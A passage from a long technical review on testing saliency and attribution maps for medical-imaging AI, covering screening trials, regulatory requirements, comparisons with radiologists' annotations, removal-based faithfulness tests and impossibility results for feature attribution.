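Supporters reply that these objections are reasons for more testing, and that maps wouldn't solve the problem. They would limit each system to the tasks for which it has evidence, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test it on data from varied hospitals before release to find out where it is less accurate, and hospitals would audit it afterwards. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run updated versions on them and compare the results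 with the known outcomes. That would be much faster than a new trial, although it wouldn't show whether radiologists respond differently to the new version.

Hospitals can detect some problems within weeks, without waiting to learn who developed cancer. Transpara's developers calibrated it so that about 10% of examinations would receive a score of 10, but in the first 80,000 women, only 7.2% of examinations in the AI group did (2,875 of 39,996). A hospital that noticed a gap like this wouldn't know from the gap alone whether the program was missing cancers or its patients were healthier than expected.

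Harm to patients takes longer to appear. At the control group's rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, a clinic that screened 10,000 women would expect about 18. If a faulty update raised the rate by 20%, the clinic would see three or four more, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and it would have to wait up to two years to count them. The delay would be even longer for a model that predicts lung cancer six years ahead. Maps, or tests that edit the image, could reveal that a network had started responding to a new scanner's markings long before the clinic could detect the resulting harm in patient outcomes.

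Another difficulty is the cost of large trials. The MASAI team calculated that it needed to enrol about 100,000 women for at least an 80% chance of showing that the interval cancer rate stayed within its limit. Few developers attempt anything similar. Genin and Grote, in *Randomised Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, write that most studies of medical AI are retrospective, take place outside the clinic, and tend to measure substitutes for the outcomes that matter to patients. Sybil has unusually good external validation, but this validation consists of AUCs on existing scans. If hospitals required a trial like MASAI before routine use, Sybil would have to wait for one, however good its maps were.

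### Reasons a patient can use

Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some decisions, but not for those that doctors and patients make together. He takes an example from Bjerring and Busch, in which an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate and describe the side effects, but can't explain why this treatment is likely to work better than the alternatives. She may need to know that before she can weigh the treatment against what matters to her.

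This is a persuasive argument for some kind of explanation, but a weak one for attribution maps. A heatmap over the tumour would not show her why removing both breasts was better than removing one. Maps are more useful when the decision is about what to examine next. If a lung-cancer network predicts a high risk and its map faithfully highlights a nodule, the doctor can explain to the patient why a follow-up scan of that nodule makes sense. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that the need for explanation depends on the clinical context and will probably be high while a system is new.

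### What regulators ask for

US regulations distinguish software that marks suspected lesions from software that only flags a scan. For software that marks lesions, the FDA requires evidence that readers perform better with it in the population it is meant for. The FDA also asks developers, in its guidance, to define when a mark counts as correct. Agreement with a reference standard therefore matters for these devices, but only because the marks are their output. The FDA asks for similar evidence of improved reader performance for software that rates a lesion the radiologist has already found.

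Triage software moves urgent scans up the queue. Under the regulation that defines this category, the device does not mark, highlight or direct attention to a location in the original image, so software with a heatmap that guided the radiologist to part of the scan would not qualify. Developers have to show how accurately the software flags scans. A model such as Sybil, which predicts future cancer from a whole scan, doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.

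In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The agencies ask developers to clearly communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, along with its logic "when available", which allows for devices whose logic nobody can explain. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices from January 2025, the FDA recommends that developers describe the model, report its performance in relevant groups of patients and plan how to monitor it after release. FDA guidance, draft or final, is not legally binding.

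The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring explanations. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an independent assessment before sale. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe any information the system can provide to help explain its output, but only "where applicable". Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

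None of these documents requires an attribution map, sets a minimum level of agreement between a map and radiologists' annotations, or prescribes a test of a map's faithfulness. The framework by Lago and colleagues proposes tests of both agreement and faithfulness, but it is not FDA policy. A European developer could offer a map as one way to help doctors interpret the output, but a map that misrepresented the network would make the output harder to interpret correctly.

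## Whether a mismatch is the fault of the map, the model or the annotation

Low overlap between an attribution map and an annotation can have three causes. The map may misrepresent a network that did use the lesion. The network may have used something else, which the map shows correctly. Or the annotation may be wrong, incomplete or a matter of opinion. The IoU can be equally low in each case, and more than one cause can affect the same scan. A developer who retrains a network because its maps miss the nodules will waste the effort if the maps were at fault.

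To tell whether the map, the model or the annotation caused a mismatch, researchers have to change one of them while keeping the other two the same. Most such evidence comes from chest X-rays.

### Comparing maps with a second group of radiologists

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, used their benchmark, CheXlocalize, to measure how much mismatch remains after allowing for disagreement among radiologists. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, marking ten findings wherever they were present in 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their overlap with the reference is the score a competent human gets.

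The researchers tested seven map-making methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, on networks trained only on labels that didn't give locations. Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121, a common convolutional network, generally did best. Averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 24% lower and its hit rate in the pointing game 29% lower than those of the second group of radiologists.

The average hides large differences between findings. For lung lesions, the category closest to the nodules in lung screening, Grad-CAM's IoU was 76% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 66% lower. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its IoU was more than double theirs. Consolidation often has no clear edge, so the most likely explanation is that the two groups of radiologists drew its borders differently. Grad-CAM had no significant advantage in the pointing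 game, which ignores borders.

Disagreement between radiologists can't explain the poor match for pacemakers, tubes and other devices, because the radiologists located these consistently. The network detected devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the map fell on the device only 35.5% of the time and the IoU was 0.163. The map may be at fault, since a coarse map can't trace a thin tube. But the network may also have recognised from other parts of the image that the patient was seriously ill and therefore likely to have a tube.

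Size and shape affected the scores as one would expect from coarse maps. In a simple regression, the IoU rose by 0.57 from the smallest to the largest examples of a finding and fell by 0.43 from the most compact to the most elongated.

IoU also rose with the network's confidence, with a rank correlation of 0.285 over all ten findings. Part of this link comes from the analysis, because Saporta and colleagues blanked the map whenever the predicted probability fell below a cut-off. A low-confidence X-ray that contained the finding therefore got an IoU of 0. In the pointing game, which they scored on X-rays that contained the finding, confidence was related to success for only four of the ten findings.

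### What a coarse grid does to a small nodule

Saporta and colleagues suspect that the coarse grid behind a Grad-CAM map explains much of the gap. Many networks reduce an image 224 pixels wide to feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. On a chest image 40 cm wide, each cell is about 57 mm across and covers about 3,300 mm². A round nodule 10 mm across covers 79 mm², about 2% of one cell.

Suppose the network used only the nodule, and Grad-CAM highlights the one cell that contains it. If the tester counts the whole cell, the IoU is 79/3,265, or 0.024, which is the highest score any map on this grid could get. A lesion would have to be about 46 mm across to reach an IoU of 0.5 with a single cell, and finer grids reduce this problem but don't solve it.

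| Cells across a 40 cm image | Width of one cell | Highest possible IoU for a 10 mm nodule |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 mm | 0.02 |
| 10 | 40 mm | 0.05 |
| 14 | 29 mm | 0.10 |
| 20 | 20 mm | 0.20 |

In practice, software smooths the grid before thresholding, so the highlighted patch can be smaller than a cell and the IoU somewhat higher. But smoothing adds no information about where in the cell the nodule lies.

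The pointing game doesn't penalise a map for highlighting too large an area, but it doesn't solve this problem either. With the usual smoothing, the brightest point lies at the centre of a cell. If a 10 mm nodule is equally likely to be anywhere in a 57 mm cell, it will cover the centre only about one time in 40, so a map could pick the right cell for every patient and still miss nearly every nodule.

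A low score for a small nodule on such a grid is therefore almost no evidence against the network. The same score for an enlarged heart, which spans several cells, would be much more worrying.

### Maps that lose to an average of other patients

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) ran four tests on eight saliency methods, using two sets of chest X-rays. One set had 10,675 images with any pneumothorax outlined, and the other had 14,863 images with boxes around any pneumonia.

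To test location, they treated each pixel's score as a prediction of whether the pixel lay inside the annotation, then calculated the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the annotation, and recall is the share of the annotation that the map highlights. The area, which is 1 for a perfect map, combines the two over every possible threshold for highlighting a pixel, so nobody has to choose one.

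The researchers included two comparisons that help separate the causes. One was a network trained directly on the annotations to locate the disease. The other was a single picture, the average of all the other patients' annotations, which they used for every X-ray.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of the eight methods | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of other patients' annotations | 0.142 | 0.465 |
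| Best of the eight methods (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions instead of single pixels, did better than the average picture. A developer who reported only Grad-CAM's score might have concluded that the network was finding the disease, even though the average picture, which used nothing from the patient's own X-ray, did at least as well.

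The trained locators learned from the annotations and scored well above any of the maps, so inconsistent annotations can't account for the maps' whole shortfall. But the comparison doesn't show whether the rest was due to the maps or to the classifiers they were meant to explain.

Arun and colleagues also scrambled the networks' weights, following Adebayo and colleagues. A method passed if its new maps resembled the originals less than maps of two different patients resembled each other. Five of the eight methods failed on the pneumothorax images and two on the pneumonia images. XRAI, whose maps matched the annotations best, failed on both, so it was among the methods least sensitive to what the network had learned. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation passed on both. Guided backpropagation had failed Adebayo and colleagues' version of the test, so the result seems to depend on the images,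 the network and the pass mark.

The remaining tests compared maps from different networks trained on the same images. The researchers trained the same design twice from different random starting weights to test repeatability, and compared two different designs to test reproducibility. They scored the maps' similarity from 0 to 1. On the pneumothorax images, two separately trained locators scored 0.976, while repeatability for the eight methods ranged from 0.176 to 0.643. XRAI again did best, and its repeatability on the pneumonia images was 0.836, slightly higher than the locators' 0.802.

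Every method failed at least one test. Poor repeatability is the hardest failure to interpret, because two networks can reach similar accuracy using different parts of the image, and faithful maps would then differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that explanations need not be the same across models. But a hospital that judged a network by its IoU could still reach a different conclusion after retraining the same design on the same data.

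### When radiologists disagree with one another

Small differences in where radiologists draw the edge of a lesion have a large effect on the IoU when the lesion is small. If one radiologist draws a nodule as a circle 10 mm across and another draws it 12 mm across with the same centre, their IoU is 100/144, or 0.69. The same 1 mm margin around a region 100 mm across gives an IoU of 0.96. In *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities*, radiologists' boxes around the heart and lungs had an average IoU of about 0.92. In Saporta and colleagues' human benchmark, the highest average IoU for a disease was 0.72, for an enlarged heart.

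Radiologists also disagree about whether a CT scan shows a nodule at all. In LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans, four radiologists read each scan alone and then again after seeing the others' anonymous marks, but they did not have to agree. Armato and colleagues reported in 2011 that at least one radiologist marked 2,669 lesions as nodules of 3 mm or more, but all four did so for only 928, or 35%. Some of the disagreement was about category, since a reader could instead record the same spot as a smaller nodule or as something other than a nodule.

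Radiologists shown the same highlighted region may disagree about what it contains. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, showed 36 radiologists occlusion maps for 20 lung CT cases, half of them malignant, and asked them to describe the important regions. The radiologists marked 41 distinct regions, and the researchers found agreement on the main label, such as "vessel" or "nodule", in only five.

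That figure overstates the disagreement, because a region evidently counted only if the radiologists were nearly unanimous. The average agreement rate was 50% to 72%, depending on whether the case was benign or malignant and whether the AI had classified it correctly. The radiologists also saw only one slice of each scan. A blood vessel in cross-section can look like a small round nodule, and radiologists normally scroll through neighbouring slices to tell them apart. They knew the AI's answer too, which may have influenced their descriptions.

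Gandomkar and colleagues tested whether radiologists gave regions the same name, not whether they outlined nodules in the same place. Still, if a map highlights a spot that the annotation leaves out, and half of a new group of radiologists would call that spot a nodule, the error may be in the annotation.

Radiologists can disagree about where a cancer is even when they know there is one. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024), two breast radiologists, each with over 20 years of experience, drew boxes around cancers in 856 cases. They had pathology reports that gave the side of the cancer, but they still disagreed about its location in 54 cases. Two AI models agreed with at least one of the radiologists in 47 and 45 of those cases, so a test against only one radiologist's boxes could have counted some of these agreements as misses.

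Cases that are hard to annotate are also harder for the networks. The better of the two models, after further training on local images, detected 95.5% of cancers where the radiologists' boxes matched almost perfectly and 90.8% where they matched poorly. The annotation and the network are therefore most likely to be wrong on the same scans. Excluding every case on which radiologists disagree would remove doubtful annotations but also make the network look better than it is.

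### What must stay fixed before blaming the network

Saporta and colleagues consider a sound network with bad maps the worst case, because developers might reject the network. A researcher can attribute a difference in scores to the networks only if the comparison uses the same images and annotations for each. The map-making method must also be equally accurate for every network, a requirement that is easy to overlook.

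Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, compared DenseNet-121 with a vision transformer, a newer design that divides the image into patches and learns how they relate. They trained both on X-rays from the NIH, where the two were almost equally accurate, with average AUCs of 0.847 and 0.837. They made Grad-CAM maps for 520 findings from CheXlocalize. The map's brightest point fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and for 38.1% with the transformer.

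At least some of the transformer's lower score was probably the fault of the map, rather than the model relying more on irrelevant parts of the image. Chapagai and colleagues also made maps with two other methods, LIME and SHAP, and measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest. For the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately well (correlations of 0.51 to 0.62), but Grad-CAM agreed poorly with both (0.08 to 0.22). The researchers concluded that Grad-CAM was a weak method for explaining the transformer. Grid resolution can't explain the lower score, because the transformer's maps were finer (20 by 20 cells) than DenseNet-121's (10 by 10).

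Grad-CAM has a firmer basis in DenseNet-121, because of the way that network computes its score. It averages each final feature map over the image and adds up the averages with fixed weights. If $M_c(u,v)$ is the map's value in each cell before Grad-CAM removes the negative values and rescales the rest, then

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c)$$

where $HW$ is the number of cells, $z_c$ is the network's score for the finding and $b_c$ is a constant that the network adds for every patient. On a 10 by 10 grid, with a score of 3 and a constant of −1, the cells add up to 400, an average of 4 each. The full map therefore accounts for the whole score. It still doesn't show exactly which pixels mattered, because each cell in the last layer draws on an area of the image larger than the cell. A bright cell over the shoulder could partly reflect tissue inside the lung.

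Some mismatches occur because the network didn't detect the finding, so there is little reason to expect the map to highlight it. DenseNet-121's maps peaked inside the outline for 54.1% of all 827 annotated findings in the CheXlocalize images, and for 68.7% of those the network had flagged. The peak still fell outside the outline for nearly a third of the detected findings, and neither percentage indicates what the network used to detect them.

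If maps strayed mainly because the network was wrong, a stray map should be a sign of error. Chapagai and colleagues tested this with a measure that needs no annotation. They divided the share of the map's total score that fell on the chest by the share of the image the chest occupied. A map with 90% of its score on a chest that fills 60% of the image gets 1.5, while one spread evenly over the image gets 1.

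For DenseNet-121 on NIH X-rays, this measure separated correct from incorrect positive findings no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.48. On X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, its AUC was 0.62, compared with 0.69 for the network's own confidence. Adding the measure to a confidence-based error detector calibrated on NIH X-rays never improved the AUC by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the DenseNet-121 detector worse. A map can lie on the chest without touching the lesion, so this is a weaker test than overlap with an annotation. Some reference labels may also be wrong. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, and Chapagai and colleagues think some of the network's apparent false positives there were real findings missing from the labels.

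An irrelevant object highlighted by several explanation methods is stronger evidence of a fault in the network than one highlighted by a single method. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes a network that scores patches of an X-ray and uses those scores as its map. In one wrongly diagnosed pneumothorax case, this map and three conventional ones all highlighted a chest tube. The developers concluded that the model had used the tube as a shortcut. The conventional maps explained a separate network trained on the same images, so both networks had probably learned to use the tube.

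Sybil's maps located tumours poorly in Lee and colleagues' study. Comparing more maps with more outlines wouldn't show whether the maps or the network were at fault. Sobieski and colleagues removed a visible nodule and measured the change in predicted risk, which shows whether the network used the nodule, whatever the map highlights.

### Whether newer networks have closed the gap

Two recent studies used CheXlocalize to compare newer models with radiologists. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose models that accept text and images, along with MedGemma, which is adapted for medicine. They laid an 8 by 8 grid over each X-ray, told the model which finding was present and asked it to name the square where the finding was most prominent. The table shows their results alongside those of Saporta and colleagues and of Chapagai and colleagues.

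| System | Hit rate | Radiologists' hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, DenseNet-121 (Saporta and colleagues) | 59.9% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5, asked to point | 49.7% | 80.1% |
| GPT-4, asked to point | 39.1% | 80.1% |
| MedGemma, asked to point | 17.7% | 80.1% |
| Grad-CAM, DenseNet-121 (Chapagai and colleagues) | 57.5% | 88.8% |
| Grad-CAM, vision transformer (Chapagai and colleagues) | 38.1% | 88.8% |

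The radiologists' figures differ because the top four rows average nine findings equally, while the bottom two pool 520 individual findings, so common findings count for more. Saporta and colleagues also averaged the maps of 30 trained networks and used training images from the same hospital as the test images, which would have helped their score. Even allowing for these differences, there is no sign that Grad-CAM maps have come closer to radiologists since 2022.

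GPT-5 did better than GPT-4. A radiologist judged 6.3% of its answers on frontal X-rays to be anatomically implausible, compared with 18.0% for GPT-4. Gosai and colleagues tested GPT-5 within a month of its release in August 2025, so the results don't cover later models. The answers also aren't attribution maps, and a model that points to the right place when told that a patient has pneumonia might still rely on something else when asked for a diagnosis.

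A model can also score highly for pointing by choosing the place where a disease usually appears. For an enlarged heart, GPT-4 consistently chose the central squares and scored 89.1%, while GPT-5, whose choices varied more from patient to patient, scored 72.0%. Arun and colleagues' average picture succeeded in a similar way. Guessing the usual location helps less in a test on nodules, which can occur almost anywhere in the lungs.

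Networks designed to locate disease have also improved most clearly on nodules. *CLARiTy* (2025) presents a vision transformer that produces its own location maps without Grad-CAM. At a required IoU of 0.5, it scored 0.154 on nodules with images 224 pixels wide and 0.231 with images 512 pixels wide, while none of the earlier methods in the comparison exceeded 0.013. The gain suggests that earlier scores were low partly because of the location methods and partly because nodules are difficult to locate. But the network and the method changed together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Even with the larger images, the model failed to reach the required overlap for most nodules.

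## Whether faithfulness can be measured without radiologists' annotations

Supporters of the faithfulness position reject annotations as the standard for explanation maps, so they need another way to check whether a map reflects the network. Scrambling the network's weights is only a minimum test. The most common alternative is to remove parts of the image in order of their scores on the map and record how the network's output changes.

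### Deletion and insertion tests

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two such tests in *RISE*. They objected to human annotations because a network might recognise a car partly by the road beneath it, which lies outside the box a person would draw around the car.

The deletion test has five steps:

1. Run the network on the intact image and note the probability of the predicted class.
2. Rank the pixels by their scores on the map.
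3. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a constant value, such as grey, and run the network again.
4. Continue down the ranking until nothing is left, and plot the probability against the share of the image removed.
5. Calculate the area under this curve. The smaller the area, the better the map.

Suppose two methods produce different maps for the same scan and the same network.

| Share of the image removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
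|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of cancer, removing in map A's order | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability of cancer, removing in map B's order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.26 for map A and 0.55 for map B. Map A does better because the probability drops sharply as soon as its top-ranked quarter is removed.

The insertion test instead starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the order the map ranks them. The probability should rise early, so a larger area under the probability curve is better. A map that highlights an ECG electrode can do well on both tests if the network used the electrode.

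These areas have no natural pass mark, because they depend on the network and the image as well as the map. If removing pixels in random order gave an area of 0.28, map A's 0.26 would be unimpressive. Careful testers therefore include a random order for comparison.

### Why blank pixels are a problem

As with occlusion, the output may change simply because the network has never seen an image with grey holes in it. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that, during insertion, the network may classify the image as a balloon if the restored pixels happen to form an oval on a plain background. They used a blurred background for insertion to avoid sharp edges. For deletion they kept constant values, because a good network can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

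In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the effect can be. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the useful information, and the original network had failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

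Jain, Salman and colleagues found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) that blacking out patches of photographs pushed a convolutional network towards answers such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze". Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. They also ran a removal test on maps from LIME, a method that hides different combinations of regions and fits a simple model to the outputs. Removing regions according to the network's own maps changed its predictions no faster than removing them according to random maps, so the test couldn't distinguish an explanation from noise.

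Medical images may be even more vulnerable. A black patch over a lung nodule could look like a pocket of air, which can itself be a sign of disease. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), a study of medical classifiers, reports removal tests but does not treat them as a measure of faithfulness, because replacing pixels easily distorts the subtle patterns that such classifiers detect.

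### Retraining, realistic replacement and attention masking

Hooker and colleagues' remedy was to train new networks from scratch on altered images. In every training and test image, they replaced the pixels a map ranked highest with the average colour. If those pixels were informative, the new networks should do badly even though they were trained on images with pixels removed. Maps from plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation identified informative pixels no better than random choice. Two methods that combine many noisy versions of a map did far better.

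However, the retrained network is not the one the map was meant to explain. Suppose a network detects lung cancer from nodules, and many of the same patients have emphysema. If the nodules are removed from the images, a new network may learn to use the emphysema instead, and its accuracy may barely drop. A map that correctly highlighted the nodules would then get a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of network and the problem of redundant information. They recommend testing at several levels of removal, since accuracy should fall sharply once all the redundant features are gone.

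Retraining also lets the network learn from the shape of the holes, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. If a map always marks the nodule for removal, the retrained network can learn that a round gap in the lung means cancer. Its accuracy then stays high, so a good map scores poorly. Rong and colleagues instead filled the gaps with values estimated from neighbouring pixels, plus a little noise, to make the gaps harder to detect. Tests with and without retraining then ranked the methods in much the same order, so researchers could skip the retraining and save up to 99% of the computation. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that Rong and colleagues' procedure, like retraining, still favours blurry maps.

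Vision transformers process an image as a set of patches, so a tester can leave some out, which is cleaner than painting over them. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer often kept its prediction even when large parts of the photograph were missing. In their removal test, the transformer's own LIME maps outperformed random maps and maps made for other networks, as they should. But leaving out patches doesn't work for convolutional networks, whose filters slide over an unbroken grid of pixels.

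### Four ways of removing patches from breast MRI

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested how much these choices matter in medicine. They used 1,022 MRI samples from a public challenge, each showing one breast and labelled as no lesion, benign or malignant. They trained a transformer on 792 samples, validated it on 114 and tested it on 116.

Poolpol and colleagues compared seven map-making methods. Two use only the transformer's attention weights, so they produce the same map whichever class the tester asks about. The other five are class-specific, so they can produce a separate map for "malignant". The researchers ran the deletion test on these five with four replacement strategies. Three replaced patches with extreme black values, extreme white values, or the darkest value in each image. The extreme values were far outside the range of the test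 images. The fourth strategy, attention masking, made the transformer ignore the patch.

The table gives the area under the deletion curve for four of the class-specific methods, averaged over the three classes. Lower is better.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
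| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all four methods scored about the same as random removal, and HiResCAM scored slightly worse. With attention masking, all four were clearly better than random. A developer who used only black patches might have concluded that none of the maps reflected the network. The scores with black patches are close to one third, the average a network would get over three classes if it gave every image the same output. The patches probably disrupted the network so badly that the order in which they were added hardly mattered.

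Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the replacement strategy, but their figures support a weaker claim. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM took the top two places every time, and although their order changed, the differences between them were well within the margin of error. Under attention masking, their order also depended on the test. Grad-CAM was ahead on insertion (0.637 against 0.621), and Gradient Attention Rollout on deletion over the first 30% of removals (0.110 against 0.117).

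Which class a map explained made a larger difference. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its deletion score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. A map can show fairly faithfully why the network suspected cancer but still do poorly at showing which regions mattered overall.

The study also supports separating faithfulness from agreement. Most class-specific methods located the lesion in malignant cases, but under attention masking Grad-CAM beat random removal by 0.176, while HiResCAM beat it by only 0.095. In the malignant example the researchers show, Grad-CAM's map was more diffuse than HiResCAM's. However, they judged location by eye rather than calculating an overlap score, and the deletion scores cover all three classes, not just the malignant cases.

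The classifier was only moderately accurate. It classified 57% of the test samples correctly and detected 53% of the malignant ones, with an AUC of 0.81 for distinguishing malignant from other samples. Poolpol and colleagues rightly argue that a map should reflect the network however well the network performs, but they also say they don't know whether their ranking of methods would hold for a stronger model. If a network's confidence is low to begin with, it has less room to fall when patches are removed, which could make good and bad maps harder to tell apart.

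### An earlier comparison on brain MRI

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, had already scored the same maps for both faithfulness and agreement with tumour outlines. They trained convolutional networks to grade brain tumours from four types of MRI scan, with an average accuracy of 88%, and tested 16 explanation methods that were standard at the time. To measure faithfulness, they removed features in the map's order of importance and measured how much faster accuracy fell than with random removal. To measure agreement, they calculated the intersection over union (IoU) between the map and the outlined tumour.

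They also built a test with a planted signal. A generative model drew artificial tumours that were round for low grade and irregular for high grade. On one type of scan, T1C, the shape always matched the correct grade, while on another, FLAIR, it matched 70% of the time. To check which scan a newly trained network relied on, the researchers made the two contradict each other, and the network followed T1C almost every time. A faithful map should therefore have highlighted the tumour on T1C, so the researchers measured what share of the map's total score fell there.

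| Method | Removal test (higher is better) | IoU with real tumour | Share of map on planted tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Plain gradients | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

Across all 16 methods, the correlation between average removal score and average IoU is only about 0.04, so choosing the method with the highest IoU would not have helped find a faithful one. However, the IoUs were all 0.08 or lower, so the differences between them don't mean much.

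The two measures of faithfulness disagreed, which is more awkward for the faithfulness position. LIME came first on the removal test but put only 5% of its map on the planted tumour. Guided backpropagation came first on the planted-tumour test, although it had failed Adebayo and colleagues' scrambling test. It may have done well because it traces edges and the planted tumours had distinct ones. LIME may have had an advantage on the removal test because it makes its maps by removing regions. The two tests also used different networks, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in faithfulness.

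Jin and colleagues concluded that none of the 16 methods met clinical requirements, though this conclusion applies to the methods and networks of 2022. Grad-CAM, for example, produced a single map that the researchers had to copy to all four types of scan, which lowered its score on a test that required a separate map for each.

### What a planted signal can prove

Planted signals seem to solve the basic problem that nobody knows in advance what a network used. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places simple shapes on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books and trains a network to recognise the shapes. A network that succeeds presumably used the shapes, since the background is unrelated to the answer. Such tests can expose coarse maps. In *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026), Grad-CAM had an IoU of 30.7% with a planted signal, compared with 91.4% for a new method. The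 new method's developers ran that comparison, so someone independent should repeat it.

But a network may use pixels outside the planted signal. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out that pixels with no information about the class can help a network remove noise. Suppose one pixel contains the signal plus noise, and a neighbouring pixel contains only the same noise. Subtracting the neighbour leaves the signal, so a good network will use both pixels. A map that highlighted both would be faithful, but highlighting the neighbour would lower its score.

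The network might also use only part of the signal, such as the edge of a tumour. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes getting round this by changing each part of the image, observing the effect on the output and using the results as the correct answer. Jin and colleagues used contradictory scans to apply the same idea to whole scan types, but not to regions within a scan.

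Another concern is that a triangle on a brain scan looks nothing like a tumour. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) presents a method for placing more lifelike lesions at known positions in brain MRI. But an explanation method that finds a planted lesion might still fail on a network trained on real patients' scans, because that network may rely on faint signals spread over the whole image.

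### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that some popular methods can't guarantee an answer to questions such as whether a network responds to a watermark on an X-ray. Its main theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the pixels' scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, then each pixel's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on game theory, have both properties.

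Completeness can give a pixel the same score in two networks that respond differently to a change in its brightness. Suppose an image has one pixel, with a brightness of 2 and a baseline of 0. Network A's output rises from 0 to 1 as the brightness goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Network B's output rises from 0 to 2 over the same range, then falls by 1 for each further unit of brightness. At a brightness of 2, both outputs are 1, so completeness gives the pixel a score of 1 in both cases, even though making it slightly brighter has no effect on network A and lowers the output of network B.

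Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to any rule for drawing conclusions from the scores. If sensitivity is the chance of detecting a network that responds to the watermark, and specificity is the chance of clearing one that doesn't, both in the worst case, then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A rule that detects 80% of the networks that respond cannot be guaranteed to clear more than 20% of those that don't, which is no better than guessing. The proof assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the possible networks are flexible enough to behave one way within that range and another way outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet the second assumption.

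The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, which reliably show the effect of a sufficiently small change. It also doesn't show that integrated gradients will mislead on a particular trained network, since training might rarely produce networks on which the method fails. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with experiments on three sets of small images, including handwritten digits and clothing. All five methods they tested, including plain gradients and LIME, performed close to random guessing. But the experiments tested single pixels, while a radiologist wants to know about a nodule or an electrode.

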